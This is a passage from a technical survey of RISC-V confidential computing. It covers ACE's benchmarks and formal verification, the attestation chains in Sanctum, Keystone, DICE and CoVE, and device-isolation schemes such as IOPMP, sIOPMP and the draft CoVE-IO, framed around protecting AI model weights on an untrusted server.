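- 140 × 2.25 MiB = 315 MiB with 4 KiB pages
- 71,680 × 9 bytes = 630 KiB with 2 MiB pages

Even the larger figure is about 0.2% of the memory it describes, although it is in addition to the 280 MiB of G-stage page tables.

Rust's rules prevent the TSM from consuming a token twice, but they do not guarantee that tokens are created correctly. If the code that divides a block made two tokens for overlapping memory, the compiler would not detect the error. That code is among the parts that IBM and its partners chose to prove correct.

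### The P550 experiment

Ozga and colleagues used a SiFive P550 evaluation board with four 1.4 GHz cores. It ran Linux 6.6.21 with patches for CoVE and for the board. They compared a normal VM on a system without ACE, a normal VM on a system with ACE, and a TVM. Every comparison is between virtual machines, so the results leave out the overhead of virtualization itself.

**Computation.** CoreMark is a small benchmark that mainly exercises the processor. The team ran 4, 8 and 16 copies at once, in VMs with one virtual processor per copy. The table gives mean scores from three runs, and higher is better.

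| Copies | Normal VM, no ACE | Normal VM, with ACE | TVM | TVM compared with no ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30,003 | 30,387 | 29,373 | −2.1% |
| 8 | 32,191 | 32,368 | 31,614 | −1.8% |
| 16 | 32,952 | 33,055 | 32,822 | −0.4% |

With four copies, the two scores differ by less than the standard deviation of either. It makes sense that they are close, because the trusted software runs only when something interrupts the guest, as with Keystone, and the hardware translates addresses through two sets of page tables in both kinds of VM.

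**Kernel operations.** LEBench times basic Linux operations such as creating a process or reading a file. Most took about as long in a TVM as in a normal VM. Mapping memory and handling page faults were 5% to 16% faster in the TVM, possibly because the TSM never pages memory out and handles timers in M-mode without involving the hypervisor. Reading the clock was much slower, probably because the board lacked the hardware for it and the TSM had to emulate that hardware.

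Normal VMs, which do not use ACE, were also somewhat slower at file reads and writes, page faults and context switches when ACE was present. Ozga and colleagues suspect that the slowdown comes from the experimental Linux patches, which add steps for every VM, and from the extra layer of the TSM.

Performance fell most in the network test, which used the nginx web server. A second machine on the same network switch requested a 615-byte file 10,000 times, and the team averaged five runs. Normal VMs served between 550 and 1,350 requests a second. The TVM reached 48% of the normal VM's throughput when there were no more virtual processors than harts.

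Ozga and colleagues attribute the overhead to two causes. The guest copies all its traffic through a bounce buffer, and each exchange with the hypervisor requires a full switch. The switch clears the caches, so the guest has to fetch its data from memory again when it resumes.

The switches probably took more time than the copying in this test, since the file data came to only about 0.8 MB a second even at 1,350 requests a second. Larger files would spread the time spent on each switch over more data. A model server that computes for several seconds before sending a short answer would also slow down less, but one that had to pass its data to an accelerator this way might become much slower.

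When the VMs had more virtual processors than the board had harts, throughput fell by up to a factor of eight. The team does not expect this to matter much in practice, because embedded systems rarely share harts so heavily.

Boot time, measured from requesting a VM to logging in over the network and averaged over eight boots, rose from about 10 seconds to as much as 30 in a TVM. A TVM takes longer because the TSM has to copy and check it, and the guest then loads the rest of its system through the slower input and output path. Adding virtual processors lengthened the boot further, probably because they interrupt each other to stay synchronized, and each interrupt can cause another switch and another cold cache.

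### What the board lacked

The P550 board implements an early version of the hypervisor extension and does not meet all of CoVE's requirements, so the TSM had to fill several gaps in software.

| Missing on the board | What the TSM did instead | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| IOPMP, the rule-based check on device accesses | Nothing | ACE could not stop a device from reading confidential memory |
| A hardware root of trust for attestation | Used a fixed key written into the software | The tests showed that the check works, but gave no real proof of identity |
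| A timer that the guest controls directly (the Sstc extension) | Imitated the timer | Extra traps |
| Direct access to the clock | Imitated the clock | Slow clock reads |
| A record of the instruction that caused a trap | Read the instruction from the guest's memory | Extra work at some traps |

The lack of IOPMP is by far the most serious gap. The hypervisor controls the network card and the disk, so a hostile one could make either device copy a TVM's memory into the ordinary region, and PMP would not stop the transfer. The experiment therefore measures how fast ACE runs, but on this board ACE did not protect a TVM from the attacker in its threat model.

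The missing timer and clock probably made ACE slower than it would be on a newer chip. Adding an IOPMP could slow ACE down, since it would check every device transfer.

IBM's project page, *Assured Confidential Execution (ACE) for RISC-V*, lists IOPMP and Sstc among the hardware requirements. It offers a version that runs on an emulator and describes ACE as "an active research project, without warranties of any kind". Developers are still connecting the attestation check to disk encryption. When they finish, a TVM will be able to receive its disk key from the TSM and unlock its own disk, which is how a model's owner would want to deliver the weights. ACE has no secure way to update a TVM, although Wilde and colleagues designed Keyfort to be compatible with ACE.

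### How much of ACE is proved

Rust's compiler prevents most memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but only in code that follows its rules. Software that controls hardware sometimes has to break those rules, and Rust requires programmers to mark such code as "unsafe". ACE's TSM has 55 unsafe blocks, which contain about 240 of its 8,000 lines. About 90 of those 240 lines are assembly code that saves or changes registers. A mistake in an unsafe block can undo the guarantees for the rest of the code, so these blocks need the closest checking.

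The team checks them with RefinedRust, a verification tool. A programmer specifies what must be true before a function runs and what the function guarantees afterward. RefinedRust translates the code and these conditions into Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. It proves what it can automatically, and a person supplies the remaining steps. By May 2025, Ozga and colleagues had proved that a core part of the TSM, including page tokens, is memory-safe.

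The main progress since then came in October 2026. In *Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code*, Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues (2026) proved that about 600 lines of ACE's memory management code, including page tokens and the page allocator, are memory-safe and meet their specification. For the function that divides a large token, the proof splits ownership of the block into one piece per new page. Each new token uses up one piece, so two tokens can never cover the same memory. The proof took 191 lines for this 16-line function.

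Work on the proofs uncovered two bugs in the page allocator that people had missed while writing the specifications by hand. One was a faulty bounds check, which an attacker could not exploit in the current code but might have been able to after later changes. The other made the TSM lose track of part of its memory at start-up.

The verified code is about 7.5% of the TSM. Verifying it took around 320 lines of specification, 1,350 of supporting definitions and 1,460 of proof, or about five lines for each line of code. At that rate, verifying the other 7,400 lines of code would take nearly 39,000 more lines of specification, definitions and proof. The number could be higher, since Ozga and colleagues expect the size of a proof to grow with the square of the size of the specification. Nobody has yet proved the property that a tenant cares about most, that the hypervisor cannot learn or change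 what a TVM computes.

Memory safety does not guarantee that property. When the TSM switches from a TVM to the hypervisor, it has to save and replace the contents of every register through which information could pass. For example, a guest can write to the `vsscratch` register and the hypervisor can read it, so a TSM that fails to clear it could leak a secret without a memory error.

Kalani, Bourgeat and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic ISA analysis for Secure Context Switching*, looked for such omissions in ACE, Keystone, Komodo and Salus with a tool that reads the machine-readable RISC-V specification. The team, which includes two of ACE's designers, found three kinds of mishandled register state and five kinds of vulnerability across the four systems, and reported them to the developers. Komodo's RISC-V version already had a full proof, but Kalani and colleagues point out that such proofs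 cover only the registers in the machine model.

ACE's TSM also shares M-mode with OpenSBI, which handles tasks such as misaligned memory accesses. Rust's compiler cannot check OpenSBI's C code, and a memory error there could overwrite the page tokens. Ozga and colleagues linked OpenSBI as a library so that it would be easier to replace or move to a less privileged mode later. Miralis already runs OpenSBI in a less privileged mode for an adapted version of ACE.

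AI may reduce the work needed for the remaining proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) presents a framework for verifying xv6, a small operating system kernel, with AI agents. Its model of a RISC-V computer includes the TLB, configuration registers, interrupts and DMA. A proof of ACE against a model like this could cover the register switch, and perhaps the device transfers that the P550 board did not check.

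## Proving to a remote party what is running

A proof that a monitor is correct helps a tenant only if the server runs that monitor. A dishonest operator could run an imitation that responds correctly but copies every secret it receives. Attestation guards against this with a chain of signatures that starts from a secret inside the chip.

*Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard names for the parties. The attester is the machine that signs claims about its hardware and software, the verifier checks those claims, and the relying party acts on the result. The company with the AI model is the relying party, and it can also be the verifier.

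### From a device secret to a released key

Suppose the company has stored its 140 GiB of encrypted weights on a rented server and kept the decryption key. Before it sends the key, it needs the chip manufacturer's public key, the hash of a monitor it accepts and the hash of its own server program. The exchange below combines Sanctum's boot process, which Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas (2018), in *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor*, describe, with the protocol in *Sanctorum*:

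1. At reset, code in the chip's read-only memory turns the device secret into a key pair. The manufacturer has already signed the public half.
2. The boot code hashes the monitor, derives a key pair for it, and signs the monitor's hash and public key with the device's private key. It then erases the device's private key from memory.
3. The monitor hashes the server program as it loads.
4. The company sends a nonce (a fresh random number) and its half of a key exchange.
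5. The program replies with its own half and a report signed with the monitor's key. The report contains the program's hash, the nonce and both halves of the exchange.
6. The company checks the three signatures, from the manufacturer, the device and the monitor. It then compares the two hashes and the nonce with the values it expects.
7. If everything matches, the company encrypts the decryption key with the secret that the exchange produced and sends it.

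The nonce stops the operator from replaying an old report. The exchange uses Diffie-Hellman. The company picks a secret number *A* and sends *g*^*A* mod *p*, and the program picks a secret number *B* and sends *g*^*B* mod *p*. Both can then compute *g*^(*AB*) mod *p*, but an eavesdropper cannot.

The report has to include both halves of the exchange. Otherwise, the host could forward a genuine report but replace the program's half with its own, and the company would encrypt the key for the host.

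### A key that depends on the monitor

Sanctum's boot code computes the monitor's key from the device's private key and the monitor's hash:

monitor key = KDF(SHA3(device key, SHA3(monitor)))

The key derivation function (KDF) turns a seed into a key pair. If an operator changes one byte of the monitor, the chip derives a different key for it. The modified monitor can publish its own key, but it cannot invert the hash function to recover the device's key or the unmodified monitor's key.

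A manufacturer that writes the device secret into each chip could keep a copy and impersonate the chip later. Lebedev and colleagues avoid this with a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny manufacturing differences. Theirs contains pairs of identically designed oscillators. Which oscillator in a pair runs faster determines one bit, and the size of the difference shows how reliable that bit is.

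Some of these bits change between readings, so the chip cannot use them directly as a key. When the manufacturer first sets up the chip, the boot code picks a random secret *s*, reads the oscillator bits *e* and publishes *b* = *As* + *e*, where *A* is a public matrix and all arithmetic is modulo 2. Without *e*, an attacker cannot feasibly recover *s*.

For example, let *s* be (1, 0) and let *A* have the rows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so *As* is (1, 1, 0). If *e* is (0, 1, 1), then *b* is (1, 0, 1). At the next boot, the second oscillator pair looks unreliable, so the chip discards the second row. It subtracts the remaining bits of *e*, (0, 1), from those of *b*, (1, 1), and gets (1, 0), which is *s*.

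The real secret has 128 bits, and the team used 256 or 512 oscillator pairs. In a room-temperature test with 512 pairs, the most reliable 90% of them gave no errors in 1,024 readings.

The boot code must also clear memory so that a malicious monitor started after a reset cannot read secrets left from before it. On a simulated 1 GHz system, clearing 1 GB took 2.35 of the boot code's roughly 2.4 seconds. At that rate, clearing 256 GiB would take about ten minutes. A server would need faster hardware for this, or it could discard the old key if it encrypts its memory.

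### What Keystone and CoVE sign

Keystone splits the evidence into two reports, according to Keystone's *Attestation*. The first, signed at boot with the device's root key, contains the monitor's hash and public key. The second, signed with the monitor's key, contains the enclave's initial hash and up to 1 KB of arbitrary data from the enclave, which is ample space for a nonce and the enclave's half of a key exchange.

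Developers find the expected enclave hash by running the enclave in the QEMU emulator and saving the hash from its report. The company should do this on its own computer, since an operator could supply the hash of an altered program.

CoVE has more layers to identify, and it uses a standard called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Bravi, Sisinni and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the TCG DICE Specification into the Keystone TEE Framework*, added the same standard to Keystone, whose own report format follows no standard. In DICE, each layer of software receives a secret derived from the layer below:

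- secret₀ = H(device secret, hash of layer 0)
- secretₙ = H(secretₙ₋₁, hash of layer *n*)

Here H is a one-way function. Once the boot code has computed secret₀, the hardware blocks access to the device secret until the next reset. A change to one layer changes its secret and the secrets of all the layers above it, even if the code in those higher layers is the same.

Each layer can also issue a certificate for the next. Under CoVE, the hardware root of trust certifies the machine-mode firmware, which includes the RDSM. The firmware certifies the TSM, and the TSM certifies the TVM. Sahita and colleagues expect the silicon manufacturer to certify the root. The remote party can therefore see which layer has changed, and might accept a new firmware version while rejecting an unknown TSM.

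A July 2026 draft of the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* puts the evidence into extensions of X.509 certificates, the format that secure websites use, so verifiers should be able to reuse much existing software.

### ACE's sealed payload

A railway controller may have no network connection, so its owner cannot send it a nonce. ACE therefore also supports what Ozga and colleagues call local attestation, in which the owner supplies the expected hashes and the secrets in an encrypted file. (The term more often means that one enclave proves its identity to another on the same machine.) The file is called a TEE attestation payload, and it works as follows:

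1. The owner encrypts the hashes and secrets with a symmetric key, using AES-GCM-256.
2. The owner puts that key in a lockbox, which only the private key of the target machine's TSM can open. A file can have several lockboxes, one for each machine that may run the VM.
3. At promotion, the TSM opens the lockbox and decrypts the payload.
4. The TSM compares the expected hashes with its own SHA-384 measurements of the VM's code and data, hardware description and initial processor state.
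5. If they match, the TSM stores the secrets in confidential memory, and the TVM requests them with a special call.

The hypervisor handles the file but cannot read it. It might be able to make its own payload for an altered VM, because creating the lockbox requires only the TSM's public key. The altered VM would start, but it could not decrypt the owner's disk or weights without the owner's secrets.

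An attacker could also copy the file now and wait for a quantum computer that can break today's common public-key encryption. ACE's lockbox therefore supports ML-KEM, a key-encapsulation method designed to resist such computers. The sender uses the recipient's public key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext, and the recipient uses its private key to recover the secret from the ciphertext. Since each use produces a different secret, each lockbox in a file with several presumably holds a copy of the same payload key, encrypted with that lockbox's secret.

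Sanctum's Diffie-Hellman exchange is not protected against quantum computers, so an attacker who recorded the exchange could eventually recover the key to the model weights. Keystone's and Sanctum's ed25519 signatures are also vulnerable, but forging one later would not reveal a secret already sent.

### What a valid report leaves out

A valid report shows that the chip has a key that its manufacturer endorsed, but not that the circuits work correctly, because hardware "defies cryptographic measurement", as *Sanctorum* puts it. A chip with the XuanTie C910's memory bug could still produce a valid report, so the company has to decide which chip models to accept.

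A nonce proves that the report is new, not that the software it describes is up to date. An operator could reinstall last year's monitor, which has a known bug, and the chip would still give it a genuine key. Sahita and colleagues list such downgrades among the threats to CoVE. The company can prevent this by removing the old monitor's hash from its list of accepted values. An ACE machine without a network has no such list, so an old VM with its old payload would probably still start.

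The hash covers only what the monitor loaded at launch, so an operator could restore an earlier copy of the encrypted disk without changing the report. This hardly matters for fixed model weights, but it could reset a counter that limits how often a customer may use the model. Keyfort, the extension to Keystone's monitor described earlier, aims to protect saved data. The report also does not cover accelerators, which need their own attestation.

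### Checking behaviour after launch

HPCCFA, an extension to Keystone by Pott and colleagues, uses a second enclave, the checker, to look for signs of an attack in the first enclave's event counts. The first enclave's launch measurement includes the checker's hash, and the monitor won't run the first enclave without the checker. A remote owner can therefore confirm from the ordinary attestation report that the checks are in place.

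The checker works from a map of all the legitimate paths through the program. For each stretch between two measurements, it looks for whole numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, none of them negative, that satisfy

*m* = *p* + *x*₁*v*₁ + *x*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *m* is the list of measured counts, *p* is the counts for a path without loops, and each *v* is the counts for one pass through a loop. Suppose a path executes 40 instructions, 4 branches and 6 memory loads, and its only loop adds 10, 1 and 2 on each pass. The counts (70, 7, 12) are valid because they match three passes. The counts (72, 7, 12) don't match any number of passes, so the monitor stops the enclave.

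This method should never reject a legitimate run, but it can miss attacks. When a stretch contains many different loops, some combination of them can produce almost any counts.

Pott and colleagues tested a small cryptographic program that took 0.81 seconds without the checks. They simulated attacks by replacing one block of instructions in a recorded run. The VisionFive 2 board could record only three counters at once, so they simulated the others.

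| Set-up | Stretches measured | Altered stretches caught | Caught, weighted by instructions | Run time | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 counters | 30 | 74% | 0% | 1.88 s | 1 min 29 s |
| 17 counters | 30 | 90% | 9% | – | 1 min 40 s |
| 17 counters, 49 more measurement points | 102,619 | 100% | 100% | 11.7 s | 23 min 13 s |

The weighted figures matter more because the program spent nearly all its time in a few long stretches, where the first set-up caught almost nothing. The extra measurement points fixed this but made the program 14 times slower. Only 788 of the 102,619 stretches were distinct, so reusing earlier results would cut the checking time to 1 minute 9 seconds.

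The checking code ran on a separate Intel server because the team had not yet moved it into the second enclave. The code also cannot handle recursive functions, and an attack that changed only data while following a legitimate path would leave the counts valid. The results show that the idea works for small programs, but it is too slow to be practical for a model server.

### Who vouches for the device key

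All of these schemes need someone the remote party trusts to confirm that the device key belongs to a genuine chip. Nobody confirmed this in the main tests of Keystone and ACE. ACE's test on the P550 board used a key hardcoded in the software, and anyone who extracted that key could open the lockboxes and read the owner's secrets. Keystone includes a test key pair in its bootloader's source code and, according to its documentation, cannot provide secure storage for a real one.

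Lebedev and colleagues also describe a version of Sanctum for programmable chips in the cloud. The chip creates a new device key at every boot, and the cloud provider signs it. This would not satisfy the company with the model, because it would have to rely on a signature from the cloud provider, which it distrusts.

Open designs for a hardware root of trust offer a better arrangement. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* describes a certificate in which the chip's creator vouches for the hardware, the first two stages of firmware and a unique device key. A separate certificate covers a key that the chip's owner manages. On a rented server the owner would normally be the operator, so the company should insist on a certificate chain that leads back to the creator. CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra, a root of trust that chip makers can build into a larger chip. Caliptra stores the measurements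 taken at boot and signs reports of them. A RISC-V server maker could adopt either design, but it would also have to certify each chip's key and tell customers when a key is no longer safe.

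## Keeping devices out, and letting trusted devices in

A valid attestation report identifies the software that controls the harts, but a network card or an accelerator can access memory without going through a hart. The host's driver gives the device an address and a length, and the device sends read and write requests over the chip's bus. PMP, page tables and the hart's MPT lookup don't apply to these requests, because all three act inside the processor core.

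The chip needs separate checks between its devices and its memory. By default, these checks should keep every device out of confidential memory. A model server also needs a safe way to let through its accelerator, which has to receive the weights.

### Checks on the way to memory

The most common check is an IOMMU, which translates the addresses devices use, much as page tables do for programs. A device can reach only the pages that the IOMMU's tables map for it. On an ordinary server, the operating system writes those tables to protect itself from faulty devices, so they are no defence when the operating system is the attacker.

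Sahita and colleagues propose giving a supervisor domain its own IOMMU. The domain's software writes the tables for its devices, and the MPT stops other domains from reaching the IOMMU's control registers. But the host also has an IOMMU and could map confidential pages in it, so a draft extension called IO-MPT checks device requests against the MPT as well.

A hart runs one domain at a time, so it needs only that domain's MPT. A device can go on reading and writing while its domain is not running on any hart, so the tables of all domains must stay active for devices. The hardware has to choose the right one for each request, in an order that Ortiz sets out:

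1. A classifier uses the device's identity to find its domain and its IOMMU.
2. The IOMMU translates the address in the request to a physical address.
3. A checker looks up that physical address in the domain's MPT and allows or blocks the access.

If the host programs its network card to read the confidential VM's page at 0x240007000, the checker finds no permission in the host's table and blocks the request. A device cannot trap as a hart does, so the hardware may log an error for the RDSM instead.

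Under CoVE, all confidential VMs share one domain and therefore one MPT, so the MPT can't stop one VM's device from reading another VM's memory. The TSM has to prevent that through the IOMMU's page tables.

IOPMP works more like PMP. It stores a numbered list of rules, each giving an address range and its permissions, and applies them according to which device sent the request. Each device, or each channel of a device, has a requester number, and a bitmap links that number to sets of rules. Suppose set 0 covers a network card's receive buffer, transmit buffer and control registers, and set 1 covers an accelerator's working memory. The card's bitmap is then 01 and the accelerator's is 10. The monitor can cut off the accelerator by setting its bitmap to 00, however many rules set 1 contains.

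Keeping the rules inside the chip makes them harder to tamper with physically and gives each check a fixed delay. The RDSM can also lock rules so that they stay in force even if an attacker later takes it over. ACE could not block devices on IBM's test board because the board had no IOPMP.

WorldGuard, a proposed extension, attaches a world number to every request, and each resource accepts only requests from permitted worlds. The system assigns programs and resources to worlds by the time it boots and keeps those assignments until a reset. Fixed assignments could suit a machine dedicated to one model, but not a cloud server that creates confidential VMs on demand.

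| Check | Where the rules are | Unit of memory | Changes while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | Page tables in memory | Page | Yes |
| IO-MPT | One table per domain in memory | Page | Yes |
| IOPMP | Storage inside the checker | Any address range | Yes, unless locked |
| WorldGuard | World numbers on requests and resources | A resource or memory region | No |

### More than a thousand rules in sIOPMP

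Some DMA controllers can split one transfer among as many as 1,024 buffers, and each buffer may need its own rule. A list of rules that long is hard to search quickly. The number of devices is also a problem, because IOPMP has identifiers for only 64, and a single physical card can appear as many virtual devices.

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2024) address both limits in *sIOPMP*. For comparison, they built an ordinary IOPMP from existing PMP circuits. It checked every rule within one clock cycle, so each added rule lengthened the chain of logic. On a programmable chip with a top speed of 60 MHz, this version met its timing requirements with 128 rules but not with 1,024.

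sIOPMP compares rules in pairs and then compares the results, so 1,024 rules take about ten rounds instead of one long chain. It also spreads the work over two or three clock cycles. With three, it handled more than 1,024 rules at full speed. At 512 rules, comparing in pairs also cut the extra lookup tables from 17.3% to about 1.2%.

The added cycles delay each request slightly. In a worst-case test with two-cycle checks, 64 consecutive read bursts took 1,575 clock cycles instead of 1,510. When two devices kept the bus busy with reads, throughput fell only from 5.18 to 5.08 bytes per cycle, because the checks on different requests overlapped.

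To support more devices, sIOPMP keeps the rules for up to 63 busy ones in the checker and puts the rest in a protected table in memory. When a device from the table sends a request, the checker interrupts the security monitor, which loads the device's rules. Loading eight rules took 341 cycles. The checker has room for only one such device at a time. In a test where two devices competed for that place and one sent ten times as many requests as the other, the busier device lost 85% of its throughput. The monitor can avoid this by moving a device that becomes busy into one of the 63 regular places.

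Rewriting a device's rules while it is active could briefly let it access both its old and new memory. The monitor therefore blocks the device until the change is complete, which took 909 cycles for 64 rules. An IOMMU instead has to clear old translations from its cache through a queue of commands, which can take up to a millisecond.

This difference matters most for network cards, because their drivers constantly map and unmap small buffers. The table lists the network throughput each method lost compared with an unprotected system.

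| Protection | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| sIOPMP | Less than 3% |
| IOMMU that clears old translations immediately, one core | 25% to 38% |
| The same IOMMU, several cores | 20% to 27% |
| Bounce buffer in an AMD confidential VM | 23% to 24% |

An IOMMU loses less performance if it clears translations in batches, but a device can then still reach a page for a while after the driver has withdrawn it. Combining sIOPMP with a batching IOMMU prevented this late access and was 19% faster than using only a strict IOMMU, which clears each translation immediately.

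These comparisons draw on results from different platforms. Feng and colleagues simulated their RISC-V hardware, and also imitated it on an Intel server by adding the delays they had measured. The IOMMU results came from a real Intel server, and the bounce-buffer result came from a system using AMD's technology. The broad ranking is plausible, but the gap might be different on a RISC-V server with its own IOMMU.

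An accelerator would probably gain less than a network card, because a model server can map its accelerator's memory once and keep that mapping, and the paper rates a strict IOMMU as good for a single device with fixed mappings. The simulated chip could include NVDLA, an open-source deep-learning accelerator, but the published tests measured network traffic, a memory cache service and simple DMA devices.

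Even 1,024 rules are too few for scattered confidential memory. If the 140 GiB model server from the earlier examples used 2 MiB pages, none of them adjacent, a device would need 71,680 rules to access all of its memory. sIOPMP therefore works best with a few large regions. Page tables or an IO-MPT are better suited to CoVE, which converts memory page by page.

### What a bounce buffer costs

With a bounce buffer, a confidential VM can use a device that has no access to confidential memory, but the guest has to copy the data and encrypt any secrets in it. Disk encryption and secure network connections already do this for storage and network traffic. Accelerators are harder, as AMD (2023) points out, because they compute on unencrypted data and so must take part in the encryption.

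*ACAI* (Sridhara, Bertschi and colleagues, 2023) counts the work for each transfer between a confidential VM and an accelerator on Arm's architecture. The ACAI system lets a separate card use a protected area of shared memory. In the table, "encryption steps" includes decryption.

| Accelerator and method | Copies | Software encryption steps | Hardware encryption steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the processor chip | 0 | 0 | 1 |
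| Separate card, software-encrypted buffer | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate card, direct access to protected memory | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Loading 140 GiB of weights through the software-encrypted buffer would require copying 420 GiB in total and passing all the weights through encryption software twice. Direct access to protected memory would require one 140 GiB copy and no software encryption. Across their GPU and FPGA benchmarks, Sridhara and colleagues estimated an average overhead of 49 times the native running time with the encrypted buffer, compared with 0.7 times with direct access. They used a simulator because no production Arm processor with the necessary features was available, so the difference between the two methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

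RISC-V International's *RISC-V AP-TEE-IO TG Charter* gives the same reason for the group's work on CoVE-IO: relying on ordinary shared memory hurts performance and rules out accelerators for dense computation.

### Joining an accelerator to an enclave on the same chip

CURE uses the system bus to make a device part of an enclave. The hardware can use the enclave identifiers on that bus to accept commands to a device from one enclave and reject all others. The monitor assigns the device to the enclave and determines which memory the device can access by DMA. Because a kernel-space enclave can contain the driver, the host's operating system is not involved in the traffic.

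*Composite Enclaves* (Schneider, Dhar and colleagues, 2020) extends Keystone in a similar direction without CURE's bus identifiers. A composite enclave consists of several parts on different hardware, such as a program on the processor and the firmware on an accelerator. Each part on the processor has private memory, and the parts communicate through shared regions that the operating system cannot access. To create these regions, the team changed how Keystone uses PMP so that two enclaves' memory can overlap.

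A driver can run in its own enclave. An application that uses an accelerator then has to trust the accelerator's driver and firmware, but not the code for the camera or keyboard.

If one part stops unexpectedly, the memory it shares must not return to the operating system with secrets in it. The monitor gives the surviving part sole ownership of that memory, and the surviving part can later disconnect cleanly or connect to a replacement. It is also notified that the other part has stopped, which prevents the host from substituting another device undetected.

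During attestation, a remote verifier checks each part separately. Each part's report includes the identifiers of the parts connected to it, so the verifier can link the reports and confirm that the model's program is connected to the expected accelerator.

Schneider and colleagues tested the design by connecting an FPGA running a RISC-V core and Keystone to an Arduino microcontroller that imitated keyboards, sensors and similar devices. The driver and the firmware changes for attestation came to about 2,500 lines of code. They also tested the design on an existing GPU-style accelerator, which they adapted so that several composite enclaves could use it at once while remaining isolated.

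Keystone's trusted code grew by about 600 lines, and a context switch took about 4,900 cycles instead of 4,700. Both increases are small, but the threat model is weaker. It assumes that the attacker controls the software remotely and has no physical access to the machine, and it excludes side channels. A model's owner who distrusts the server's operator also needs protection for the physical connection to the accelerator.

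### Admitting a separate card

Most large accelerators are separate cards connected through PCI Express. CoVE-IO is the draft RISC-V interface that lets a confidential VM use such a card directly. It relies on TDISP, a PCI Express protocol that defines when a card may handle a VM's confidential data. One card can serve several VMs because TDISP treats each separately usable part of the card as its own interface.

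The TSM manages this process on the processor side, and a security manager on the card does so at the other end. Putting the descriptions by Ortiz and AMD together, the sequence is:

1. The host calls `covh_connect_device`. The TSM opens a connection to the card with SPDM, a protocol for authenticating hardware. The card presents certificates for its identity and manufacturer, and the two sides agree on keys to protect the connection.
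2. The TSM generates keys for the PCI Express link and distributes them to its two ends. The hardware then encrypts and authenticates all traffic between the card and the processor chip. An attacker with a probe, or a malicious switch on the path, sees only ciphertext and cannot change it undetected.
3. The host calls `covh_bind_interface` to assign an interface to a TVM. The card locks the interface's configuration and stops its DMA.
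4. The TVM retrieves the card's certificates, measurements of its firmware and configuration, and a report of where its registers appear in memory. It can pass this evidence to a remote verifier, such as the model's owner.
5. If the TVM accepts the card, it sends its decision to the TSM, which starts the interface. Before this point, the TSM must not let the card use the TVM's memory or let the TVM use the card's registers.
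6. The card reads and writes the TVM's confidential memory directly. The IOMMU and the IO-MPT still check its requests.
7. When the TVM has finished, a stop command returns the interface to its unlocked state. The TSM also has to withdraw the card's access to the TVM's pages before anyone else uses them.

| State | Can the host change the configuration? | DMA and register access | Confidential data on the card |
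|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Yes | Ordinary memory only | No |
| Locked | No | None | No |
| Running | No | Confidential | Yes |
| Error | No | None | Yes, until the card wipes it |

The card has to lock its configuration before the TVM inspects it. Otherwise the host could present a correct configuration, wait for the TVM's approval, and then move the card's registers to different addresses. The TVM might then send commands or secrets to the wrong place.

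For teardown, Ortiz's slides show only the stop command. The mailing-list post *TDISP enablement* describes AMD's equivalent, in which one command undoes the assignment to the VM and a second closes the authenticated connection to the card. The host can therefore move an interface from one VM to another without authenticating the whole card again.

The release notes for the draft *CoVE-IO v0.3.0* describe changes to which component configures each part. Only the RDSM now assigns IOMMUs. The TSM programs the link keys into the processor's end of the connection through a call that the RDSM handles, so the hardware root of trust has less to do. The host also receives a record of the SPDM exchange so that it can help keep the connection alive.

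Accepting a card adds the card and its firmware to the TVM's trusted computing base. The TVM can check that the firmware is recent enough, but a genuine card with a bug will still pass. Link encryption ends at the card, so the card itself has to keep each VM's data separate.

### The parts that AMD, Intel and Arm share

TDISP, SPDM and link encryption do not depend on the processor's instruction set, so a card maker can implement them once for AMD's SEV-TIO, Intel's TDX Connect, Arm's CCA and RISC-V's CoVE-IO. Intel (2023), for example, describes TDX Connect as the processor side of TDISP.

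Each architecture still needs its own trusted manager and memory checks. On AMD processors, a separate security processor on the chip does the work that CoVE-IO assigns to the TSM. AMD's IOMMU looks up which VM owns the device, then checks that the same VM owns the page. This separates VMs more directly than the IO-MPT, which distinguishes domains but not the TVMs within a domain.

Linux developers are building common code for all four. The core of it was accepted for Linux 6.19, according to slides in the Linux Plumbers Conference's *PCI Device Authentication and Encryption*. Kardashevskiy (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, divides the remaining effort into four phases:

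1. Encrypt the PCI Express link from the host.
2. Let the guest lock and accept a device.
3. Enable private DMA and register access.
4. Add device attestation.

Kardashevskiy's February 2026 patches cover the second phase for AMD guests. An administrator locks a device by writing to one file and accepts it by writing to another. The driver can then use private memory. The patch series *coco/TSM* uses the same two files for Arm guests and enables DMA only after the guest has checked the device's evidence.

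Every architecture still needs much work. Williams (2025), an Intel engineer, wrote in December that the work still had a long way to go to "reach the starting line". Safe error recovery and deciding when to release secrets to a VM would come after that.

RISC-V is further behind. A developers' status note published by LWN lists CoVE-IO among the designs whose drivers could build on the common code, but a component map in the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* shows drivers only for Intel and AMD. Arm has since posted its own patches. CoVE-IO and IO-MPT are still drafts, although the IOMMU they extend is a finished standard (RISC-V International, *RISC-V IOMMU Architecture Specification*, 2026).

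### Has CoVE-IO run?

There appears to be no public report of a complete CoVE-IO implementation running, even in an emulator. *Updates on RISC-V Confidential Computing (CoVE) ISA, non-ISA* (Sahita and Patra, September 2024) listed emulation of the device-side table check as pending. In slides from 2025, Ortiz said that work on emulated prototypes of CoVE and CoVE-IO was under way but reported no result. The QEMU patches for supervisor domains still lacked the device-side check in July 2026.

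Cui and He later reported CoVE running on a real RISC-V chip, but their abstract does not mention giving a TVM direct access to a device. A TVM can use bounce buffers instead, so their result is not evidence that CoVE-IO works.

Arm's software is further along than RISC-V's. Linaro's *Device Assignment Enabled RME Stack on QEMU* explains how to assign a device to an Arm confidential VM in an emulator, including the locked state and a basic form of link encryption. The setup supports only one assigned device, and its measurement tools do not work properly, but developers can run the sequence and find mistakes in it.

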